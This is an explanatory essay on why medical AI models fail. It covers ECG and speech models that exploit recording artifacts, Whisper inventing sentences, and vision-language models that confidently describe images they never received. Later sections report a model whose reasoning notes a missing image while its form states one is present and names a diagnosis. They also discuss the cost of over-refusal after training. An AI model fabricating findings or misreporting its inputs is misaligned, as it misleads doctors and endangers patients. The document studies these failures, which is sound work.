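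A mismatched sampling rate can distort the timing of heartbeats. If a network built for 500 measurements a second receives a recording with 250, the 0.64 seconds between our patient's beats become 0.32, and 94 beats a minute look like 188. Software can prevent this by converting the recording to the right rate first. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that two other ECG foundation models performed better after they converted the recordings to 500 measurements a second. *IKrNet* (2025) tested its networks at eight rates between 150 and 500, and found that accuracy varied less across rates for some networks than for others.

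### Other machines, fewer leads and photographs of paper

ECG machines leave traces in the signal, as scanners do in X-rays. Altman combined a German ECG collection with a Chinese one and trained a classifier to tell them apart, using only patients without the heart condition he was studying. It reached an AUROC of 0.949, which doesn't measure the effect of the equipment alone because the patients also differed. The condition was twice as common in the German collection, so a model trained on both to detect it could use the source as a shortcut.

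Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices*, took seven foundation models trained on 12-lead hospital ECGs and tested them, without retraining, on single-lead recordings from portable devices. The task was to recognise heart rhythms, which ECG models usually do well. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on recordings from a handheld device and from 0.48 to 0.70 on recordings from an adhesive patch.

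These devices differ from hospital machines in number of leads, electrode position, hardware and noise. To isolate the effect of having fewer leads, the researchers deleted all but one or two from hospital recordings, and the average AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.35. Six of the seven models require 12 inputs, so the researchers filled the missing ones with zeros. The seventh, ST-MEM, accepts fewer leads but requires a label for each one. The patch doesn't correspond to any standard lead, so they tried different labels. On the same patch recordings, ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 depending only on the label.

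Coppola and colleagues' own model, which uses only the available leads and doesn't need them labeled, scored 0.876 on the handheld recordings and 0.815 on the patch. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed this advantage. A single lead can still be useful, though. In a 2021 competition that the study cites, scores changed by less than 2% between 12 leads and two, but the competitors had trained models for two leads. The losses in the new study come mainly from training models on one kind of input and using them on another.

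Karabayir and Akbilgic argue, with some good evidence, that ECG models transfer well between sites. One network learned from ECGs recorded in the late 1980s to predict heart failure over the next ten years. It scored 0.76 on held-out patients from the same study and 0.77 at a hospital in Memphis that used a different vendor's ECG system. On the same patients, two conventional risk formulas, which use entries such as age, blood pressure and diabetes, fell from 0.78 to 0.72 and from 0.80 to 0.71, so hand-extracted features did not prevent a drop in performance here. The researchers think that unreliable entries in the hospital's records and differences between the populations may explain the drop.

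The second example is less favourable. When a network that detects a weak heartbeat from the ECG moved to the Memphis hospital, its AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.92. But its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for moderate weakness, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood. Evidently the same network can transfer well for some diagnoses but not others, so a hospital has to test each diagnosis separately.

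Many hospitals keep ECGs only on paper, and photographs of them can have creases, shadows and blur. In *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026) turned digital recordings into clean ECG images, then damaged them in four increasingly severe steps. At the worst step, the AUROC of PULSE, an existing model for ECG images, fell from 0.793 to 0.726 for diseases of the heart's structure. The researchers' own model fell less, from 0.738 to 0.715, but still scored slightly below PULSE on the worst images. These results used 10% of the labelled training data. With 1%, PULSE scored higher on clean images and the two models were level on the worst ones. The damage was artificial, and the study's 312 real paper ECGs were scanned rather than photographed, so neither test shows how well the models work on real photographs.

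Another approach is to turn the ECG image back into a waveform before any diagnosis. *Digitizing paper ECGs at scale* tested a program for this on 1,596 images of 266 ECGs for which the original digital signals were available. The recovered signals were shifted in time by an average of 0.86 ms for scans and 1.89 ms for iPhone photographs. Both shifts are small compared with a QT interval of 400 ms. Individual errors may be larger than these averages, and the 2025 preprint of the study reports lower signal quality for phone photographs because of uneven paper, poor lighting and blur. Still, a person can compare the recovered trace with the original.

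In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, Kassem, Folkes and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial phone app that reads photographed ECGs. The app made no mistakes, while the 76 health professionals who took the same test averaged 67.1%. But the test had only eight ECGs, and an app that misread 31% of ECGs would still get all eight right about one time in 20.

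### Speech models that listened to the room

Dementia can make people pause longer or search for words, and depression can flatten the voice. The older approach measures these signs. If a patient describes a picture for 60 seconds and is silent for 18 of them, the pause share is 30%, which anyone with a stopwatch can check. Software can also measure how much the pitch varies. A network that takes in raw audio at 16,000 measurements a second receives 960,000 numbers for the same minute, which capture every sound in the room.

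The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its participants, some with the disease and some healthy, describe a drawing of a kitchen in which children steal cookies. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, used the transcripts' timestamps to cut the recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They then trained a network called wav2vec 2.0 on different parts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

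| Part of the recording | Pitt, original | Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | Mandarin recordings, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The network was most accurate when nobody was speaking. It can't have relied on long pauses, because the researchers joined all the silent pieces into one stretch before training. In another test, a network trained only on participants' speech classified participants with 83.1% accuracy from the interviewer's voice. The likely explanation is that background noise or other recording conditions differed between the two groups.

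The 63.1% accuracy that remained after cleaning probably doesn't show that the model detected disease either. Liu and colleagues used one recording each from 168 people with Alzheimer's and 99 without, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would have been right about 63% of the time.

Before this discovery, 543 papers had cited the corpus. One team had reported 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings, while audio models typically scored between 73% and 79% on versions that the organisers of two research competitions had already cleaned. Part of the higher score may have come from the sound of the recording room.

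Extracting features first didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also ran standard software that calculates 6,373 acoustic quantities, and a conventional classifier still reached 87.6% on the Pitt silences. A list that long involves little selection, and many of its quantities describe the loudness and frequencies of whatever is in the recording, including a humming machine. A short list of quantities chosen because they relate to the patient, such as the share of time spent pausing and the variation in pitch, would exclude most of that background sound.

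In *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026), Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same effect in other collections. They trained classifiers on full recordings and on the stretches where software detected no speech. The table gives the wav2vec 2.0 results as F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Collection | Condition | Speakers | Full recording | No speech |
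|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | slurred speech (dysarthria) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that cues outside speech may influence results across the field. That is plausible, but some of the four collections support it better than others. Jouaiti and Ma kept about 20% of the speakers for testing, which is three people for TORGO and seven or eight for MDVR-KCL. Scores based on so few people can change a great deal depending on which speakers are chosen. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants weren't depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The model scored only a little better, at 0.74. It may have done as well on silence as on full recordings because it had learned little from either.

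The NeuroVoz results are more worrying. NeuroVoz has more test speakers than the other Parkinson's collection and nearly equal groups, and according to its protocol, everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions. Even so, wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.65 using only the silences. Some of that could reflect the disease, since a gap between words can contain a laboured breath. Removing background noise lowered the wav2vec 2.0 score to 0.62, but the score using 88 acoustic measurements fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

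In a fifth collection, UCLASS, all the speakers stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma trained the classifier to recognise the recording site instead. It scored 0.89 on the parts without speech and 0.85 on full recordings. The silence therefore contains information about the recording site, whether or not a model uses it.

### How matching exposed the COVID-19 cough models

During the pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a few spoken words. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested this on more than 67,000 people in the UK, with laboratory tests as the reference. Their networks seemed to work at first, with an AUROC of 0.846. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar characteristics, including reported symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.619,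 a loss of about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing.

To see why, suppose 100 people are infected and 80 of them have a cough, while 400 are uninfected and 80 of those have a cough. A model that detects only coughing gives a high score to 80% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8, by the formula used earlier for hospitals.

Matching pairs each infected person with an uninfected person who has the same cough status. This leaves 100 people in each group, 80 of whom cough. The same model now gives high scores to 80% of both groups, and its AUROC is 0.5, because matching has removed the difference in cough rates that it relied on.

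COVID-19 really does cause coughing, so matching removes a true sign of the disease, and the 0.846 figure isn't false. But people can report a cough by ticking a box, so audio is worth collecting only if it adds something to that answer. The study found no evidence that audio improved on a simple symptom checker. A cough detector would also give high scores to people with influenza, so its accuracy would drop in any winter when other infections were common.

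The 0.619 doesn't prove that COVID-19 changes the voice in some subtler way. Matching, like balancing a set of X-rays, works only for cues that researchers know about and have recorded. If infected people more often made their recordings in bed, for example, a model could still use the sound of a bedroom to identify them after matching.

### Sentences that nobody said

A diagnostic language model often receives only a transcript of the conversation, produced by speech-recognition software. Transcription is itself an extraction step. It usually discards pauses and tone of voice, and it can add words that nobody said.

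Whisper is a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia. Aphasia is a loss of language that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38%, or those in roughly 50 clips, were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about people.

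Invented text was more common in transcripts of speakers with longer pauses. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the patients whose speech most needs careful assessment are also the most likely to have words they never said added to their transcripts. A doctor or model working from such a transcript has no record of the pause and may have a fluent sentence in its place.

Later tests on audio without any speech suggest why pauses are risky. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips, often a stock phrase of the kind found in subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper invented text noticeably more often in files longer than 30 seconds, and that adjusting its settings helped only a little.

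Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, barely rises when a model invents a sentence. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If Whisper adds a ten-word sentence about a drug the patient doesn't take to an otherwise perfect transcript of 1,000 words, the error rate is only 1%. For a silent clip, the rate can't be calculated because no words were spoken and the divisor is zero.

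The 1% figure comes from short research clips and the 40.3% from clips chosen because they contain no speech, so neither is an error rate for clinical use. A consultation may have fewer long pauses than an interview with someone who has aphasia, but it lasts much longer than a clip. If a consultation were as long as 30 clips, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an invented phrase, 26% of consultations would contain at least one. A hospital needs its own figure, which it can get by having people compare a sample of transcripts with the audio and count invented sentences separately from misheard words.

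Developers can reduce the risk of invented text. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper that records when each word begins and ends, invented no harmful text on the AphasiaBank recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found such text. It repeated itself in a loop on 10 recordings, and its developers fixed this by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds, because nobody can say a word that fast.

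A convincing false sentence of normal length is harder to catch. The doctor who was in the room may notice it when signing the note. After that, as with a wrongly recorded allergy, someone can find the error only by checking another source, such as the recording if the clinic has kept it. If the clinic deletes recordings once the note is signed, the transcript is the only record of the conversation.

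## What does a model do when the input is missing, wrong or ignored?

Whisper can transcribe words that nobody said during a silence, and a vision-language model can similarly describe a picture it never received. If an X-ray fails to upload, the model still receives the typed question about it and can write an answer, whereas the CURB-65 score can't be calculated when the urea field is empty.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes, without expressing doubt, an image the model never received. The paper distinguishes this from a hallucination, in which the model adds a false detail to an image it did receive. A mirage can be correct, since a model that reports a fracture in an absent X-ray may be right by luck or because the question hinted at one. The answer is still faulty because it lacks grounding, the term researchers use for an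 answer's dependence on the image it describes.

### Findings from images that nobody sent

The Stanford group wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to models without any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Averaged across the categories, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

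The researchers then added an instruction, common in benchmark tests, to base all statements on the visual evidence. Most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, probably because the instruction implies that there is an image. Telling the models that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Public chat apps flagged missing images more often than the programming interfaces that other software uses, but mentioning an attachment removed that advantage.

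When the researchers asked what type of tissue was on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with its textbook features.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro about a missing brain MRI, chest X-ray, ECG, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, to find out which diseases models invent. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may partly explain this, because it falsely mentioned an attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which invites the name of a disease. The result comes from only one model.

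When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal but didn't supply the X-ray, it returned a properly formatted report of clear lungs. An invented normal result like this could be at least as dangerous as an invented melanoma, because it might end the search for a disease, whereas a report of melanoma would prompt someone to examine the skin.

### Why ordinary training allows it

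Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to cross-entropy, the measure of error that also rewards a model for recognising the hospital. Write V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer. The best possible model that uses the image has an average error of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains with both image and question. The best possible model that ignores the image has an error of H(A | Q). The difference is

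H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the training questions ask whether there is a fracture, and the image always settles it. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If 90% are "yes", it costs only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains in training by using the image.

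Training data also rarely include a question with a missing or unrelated image, so training rarely penalises a confident answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had received the most likely image for the question. Their proofs concern ideal models and don't show what happens inside a real one, but one of their experiments fits the theory. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, only on questions with the right image, the share of blank or wrong images it treated as valid rose from 45% to 96%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model only on its own complete cases could make this problem worse in the same way.

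### High scores without pictures

Mirages can also inflate scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks, they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

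These percentages are not corrected for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with images could guess at random without them, score 50%, and appear to keep two-thirds of its accuracy. Guessing explains less on MedXpertQA-MM, which has expert-level medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of them correctly without images and 66% with images, while random guessing would give 20%.

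The study also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, which correctly answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

Researchers trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, but left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

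This result is informative about the benchmark but not about the ability to read X-rays. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which wording. A radiologist taking the test would normally not have practised on such questions. The model's advantage would disappear in a clinic, where questions don't come from that source with four answer options.

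With the images removed, GPT-5.1 also answered more accurately when the prompt still implied an image than when it asked for a guess. The first prompt left each question unchanged, while the second added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

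Asadi and colleagues propose that a model told to guess relies cautiously on obvious clues, while a model left to assume it has an image also exploits subtle patterns in the questions. They didn't examine the model's internal workings, so the extra instruction may have lowered accuracy for some other reason. Either way, benchmark designers who test a model by asking it to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without images.

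Readers couldn't tell from the written reasoning that the image was missing, because the models described an image that fitted their answer. Even the small text-only model wrote explanations comparable to those of models that accept images, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. A doctor who checked only whether the reasoning was consistent would find nothing wrong, and would discover the problem only by trying to open the image or noticing that there wasn't one.

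### Does a model ignore an image it has?

A model that scores well without images may still use an image when it has one. A doctor might suspect pneumonia from a cough and fever, then change their mind after seeing a clear X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

Some of the researchers' results show that models do use the images. For three benchmarks, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. They then gave the models the images for those questions. The table shows accuracy with images on the full benchmark and then on the remaining questions.

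| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

On MMMU-Pro, the models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had answered correctly without the image, so they must have used the images. On the medical questions, they still scored at least about twice what guessing would give. On the microscopy questions, which have five options, they did about as well as chance.

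The drops overstate the problem, because the filter removes easy questions and keeps any whose answer key is wrong. Neither the microscopy scores nor GPT-5's near-chance results on wrist X-rays show whether a model ignored the image or misread it. To find out, researchers have to change the image, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the image in each of 60 Italian medical exam questions with the same blank placeholder and ran every model ten times. The questions were chosen because they seemed to require the image.

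| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Much of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on blank images came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers although refusing is the right response to a blank image. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for Felizzi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o relied most on the images. The other models' small drops show mainly that the exam questions gave away the answers or were in the models' training data. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly diagnosed a blocked heart signal when given a blank image, and cited details of an ECG that wasn't there.

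A real image that calls for a different answer is a harder test than a blank one, because it can conflict with the text. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with the original image, a grey image, a scrambled image, a look-alike and no image. On 400 medical questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.5% with the original image, 43.5% with the grey one and 34.5% with none, so the images helped.

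Other developers trained a version further on medical images, rewarding correct answers. It scored 58.8% with the real image and 54.8% without one. The extra training had improved its accuracy by about 2 points with images and 20 points without them. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses the image to reach them.

In a larger set of tests, swapping in a look-alike image lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the medical images than it seems, because Zafar and colleagues took each look-alike from another benchmark question with a different correct answer, and that question may have asked about something else. For example, a second chest X-ray could be labelled "no" because its question was about a fracture, and still show the enlarged heart that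 the first question asked about. Some pairs had the maximum similarity score of 1.00, so they may even have been the same image used for two questions. The medical questions also had few possible answers, so accuracy had less room to fall.

The researchers also trained a model with an added reward for changing its answer when they swapped the image. Its accuracy rose to 63.3%, but it gave the same answer to real and scrambled images 70% of the time, up from 52% before the training.

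A single answer doesn't show whether a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity predicts the result. The comparison is only a proxy for image use, because identical answers may mean either that the model ignored the image or that the image confirmed what the text suggested.

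### Results on newer models

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) repeated the missing-image test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt again claimed there was one attachment, but the models had to reply in a fixed form whose diagnosis field they could leave empty. When the prompt gave no details about the patient, Claude left the field empty every time. Gemini named a diagnosis for about 6% of the missing chest X-rays, and GPT-5.4 did so for 11% of the chest X-rays and 19% of the skin photographs. These rates are far lower than those of the 2025 models, although the form may have helped by giving the models a way to report that there was no image.

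Adding one sentence about the user could undo this caution. When the prompt said that the user was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, it always declined to give a diagnosis. For 32-year-old Black patients asking about a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra can't tell whether the models reproduced a stereotype or a fair estimate of prevalence. Either way, the answer would mislead a doctor who thought it was based on the image.

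In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Software that copied only that field into the patient's record would leave out the warning. Claude also entered "true" in the field for whether an image was present in all 100 replies, including those where its reasoning contradicted this. A form filled in by a language model therefore doesn't protect against missing input the way an empty urea field does, even though it looks like structured data.

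*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates when 14 models were given black images or real images unrelated to the question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt for 76% of these inputs, and GPT-5.4 for 97%. (The study reports these results as 57.3% and 72.6% of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid.) When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the rates fell to 15% and 24%.

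The higher rates are probably overestimates, because the automated judge read only the reply and so also counted replies that accurately described the wrong image. GPT-5.4's rate ranged from 11% to 97% across the two studies, depending on the prompt, the type of faulty input and the scoring method. A hospital therefore can't use any published rate to predict how often its own software will produce mirages.

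### Wrong patient, wrong body part, unreadable image

Models can learn to refuse a question when its image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from a different field. The correct response to the last three was to refuse. Every model improved on held-out questions, which covered everyday documents as well as medicine. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

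| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a blank image as valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Treated an image from another field as valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Treated a wrong image of the same kind as valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refused a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

When two patients are mixed up, the model usually receives the right kind of image from the wrong patient. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests arrive with another patient's X-ray and these rates apply. The model would answer about 4 of those 10 before training and 2 or 3 afterwards. But after training it would also refuse about 147 of the 990 valid requests, up from 26. Staff would have to deal with about 120 extra refusals to prevent one or two answers based on the wrong patient's X-ray.

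The training helped most with blank images, which a much simpler program can detect from the pixel values. Miah and colleagues ran such a program before the model, and it caught nearly all the blank images. They added a second check that measures how closely parts of the image match the words of the question. These checks, which also separate medical images from everyday ones, took 0.17 seconds, while the model took 2.7 seconds to answer. Together, they let through about 10% of the blank and unrelated images.

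For chest X-rays from ReXVQA, the matching score had an AUROC of 0.497 for distinguishing the right X-ray from someone else's, which is no better than chance. This is expected, because a question like "Is there fluid around the lungs?" could be asked about anyone's chest X-ray, and neither the question nor the lungs identify the patient. The solution is to compare identifiers before the model runs. Medical image files normally carry the patient's number, the date and the body part in named fields, which ordinary software can compare with the request. This check fails if staff scanned one patient under another's name, because the file and the request would then agree.

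A model should have a better chance of noticing the wrong body part, because the image shows it. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) tests a related ability by changing the text instead of the image. Each of its 65,464 tests pairs a medical image with its real caption and a copy of that caption in which one medical term has been swapped for a random term of the same type. For instance, "plain x-ray of the chest" becomes "arteriography of the chest". The model has to pick the real caption, so guessing scores 50%.

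Four medical models from 2022 and 2023 scored between 49.7% and 61.8%. The best of them, M3AE, scored 76% when the changed term was a diagnostic procedure and 69% when it was a body part, but only 54% when it was a spatial term such as "left" or "right". Another of the four, LLaVA-Med, reached 69.7% after further training. Current models may do much better, but these results are no reason to rely on a model to notice that an X-ray shows the wrong side.

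There is less evidence on poor-quality images. When Ahmed and colleagues progressively blurred valid images, one trained model's refusal rate rose from 29% to 63%. Refusing is right if a radiologist couldn't read the image either, but otherwise it is a nuisance. A hospital could set its own limit for image quality by having radiologists mark a sample of images as readable or unreadable and testing a separate quality check against their decisions.

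Software can also run the model with and without the image and withhold the answer if the two replies are too similar. Asadi and colleagues report that a system of this kind for heart images, from a companion study, produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. This check requires extra runs, and it may withhold correct answers when the image only confirms what the text suggests. It also can't detect a mix-up between patients, because an answer based on another patient's scan does depend on the image.

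## Can an explanation show what the model used?

Running a model with and without an image can show that the image affected the answer, but not which part of the image did. To find out, developers use explanation methods. Some highlight part of the image, others generate an altered version, and a language model can return written reasons with its answer. To judge these methods, it helps to start with a model whose explanation is exact.

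### Three features and a million pixels

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose an invented model predicts death from pneumonia with three features:

log-odds = −4.5 + 0.05 × (age − 50) + 0.2 × (urea − 5) + 0.08 × (breathing rate − 16).

For the 71-year-old patient with a urea of 8.2 and a breathing rate of 32, it gives:

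| Feature | Added to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (age 50, urea 5, rate 16) | −4.50 | 1:90 |
| Age 71 | +1.05 | × 2.9 |
| Urea 8.2 | +0.64 | × 1.9 |
| Breathing rate 32 | +1.28 | × 3.6 |
| Total | −1.53 | 0.22, a risk of 18% |

This is a feature attribution because it assigns each input a share of the result. A doctor can see that the breathing rate contributed most, count the breaths again, and correct the entry. If the true rate is 23, it adds only 0.56 and the risk falls to 10%.

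The amounts in this explanation depend on the starting point, so age would add almost nothing if the comparison were with a 70-year-old. They also describe the model rather than the disease. Because urea tends to rise with age, a model trained on other patients might give more weight to one and less to the other.

A logistic regression could also take in the 1,048,576 pixels of an X-ray and calculate exactly how much each one contributed to the result. The arithmetic would be just as sound, but nobody could use those amounts, because a pixel's weight has no fixed medical meaning. The pixel in row 400 and column 600 may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next.

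In a neural network, a pixel's effect also depends on the other pixels. Suppose part of a network detects an edge by computing |x₁ − x₂|, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. If their brightness values are 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 0.5. Brightening the first pixel raises the result, brightening the second lowers it, and brightening both equally changes nothing. The network has used the contrast between the two pixels, which can't be determined from either one alone.

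### How software draws a heat map

A saliency map, or heat map, marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, by some measure. The simplest measure is the gradient, which is how fast the model's score S changes when one pixel changes slightly:

gradient for pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates gradients with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where they equal the weights w₁ and w₂. A network's gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one particular image. It can be zero for a decisive pixel. If the score rises with the pixel's brightness but levels off at a certain point, and the pixel is already brighter than that, brightening it slightly more doesn't change the score.

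Integrated gradients, another method, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄ to the real one. The amount for each pixel is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

These amounts add up to the difference between the two images' scores, much as the amounts in a logistic regression do. But someone has to choose the baseline, which should represent the absence of the feature. A black image is a natural choice for photographs, but on a standard X-ray air is black, and a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air. A fully black pixel in that pocket would equal the baseline, so the first bracket would be zero and the map would assign the pixel zero, even if the network depended on it heavily.

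Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method in medical imaging, works on a coarser scale. The later layers of an image network produce small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to a learned pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score for a disease, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. If the grid has 16 by 16 cells and the X-ray has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each cell covers 4,096 pixels.

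Two of these steps can mislead a doctor. Setting negative totals to zero removes any area that counted against the disease. Programs also often rescale each map so that its highest value is 1, which makes the brightest patch equally bright whether the model gave the disease a probability of 2% or 98%.

A heat map shows which parts of an image the network was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. A bright patch over the lower right lung could mean that it detected pneumonia, a drain, an old scar or an unusually sharp image of a rib. The doctor has to guess which, and will naturally think of the most sensible explanation.

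### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. As a basic test, they replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible, and a person would easily have mistaken the map for a good explanation.

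In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

The tests used images of everyday objects, clothes and handwritten digits, but the failures come from the methods rather than the images, so they are a good reason to avoid those methods in medicine too. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the network somehow. The map could still leave out the cue that decided the diagnosis.

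*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others drew their own outlines. The main measure was the area two outlines shared divided by the total area they covered. For example, two outlines of 100 squares each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33.

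Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the standard was still about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. On two findings, its overlap was higher than theirs. Grad-CAM did worst on small or complicated shapes. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the networks had an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the network or the map was at fault when the two outlines differed. The test can't separate these errors because it compares the map with a radiologist's opinion, not with the network's behaviour. If a network diagnosed pneumonia from the metal marker in the corner, an accurate map would highlight the marker and score zero, while an inaccurate map that highlighted the lung would score well.

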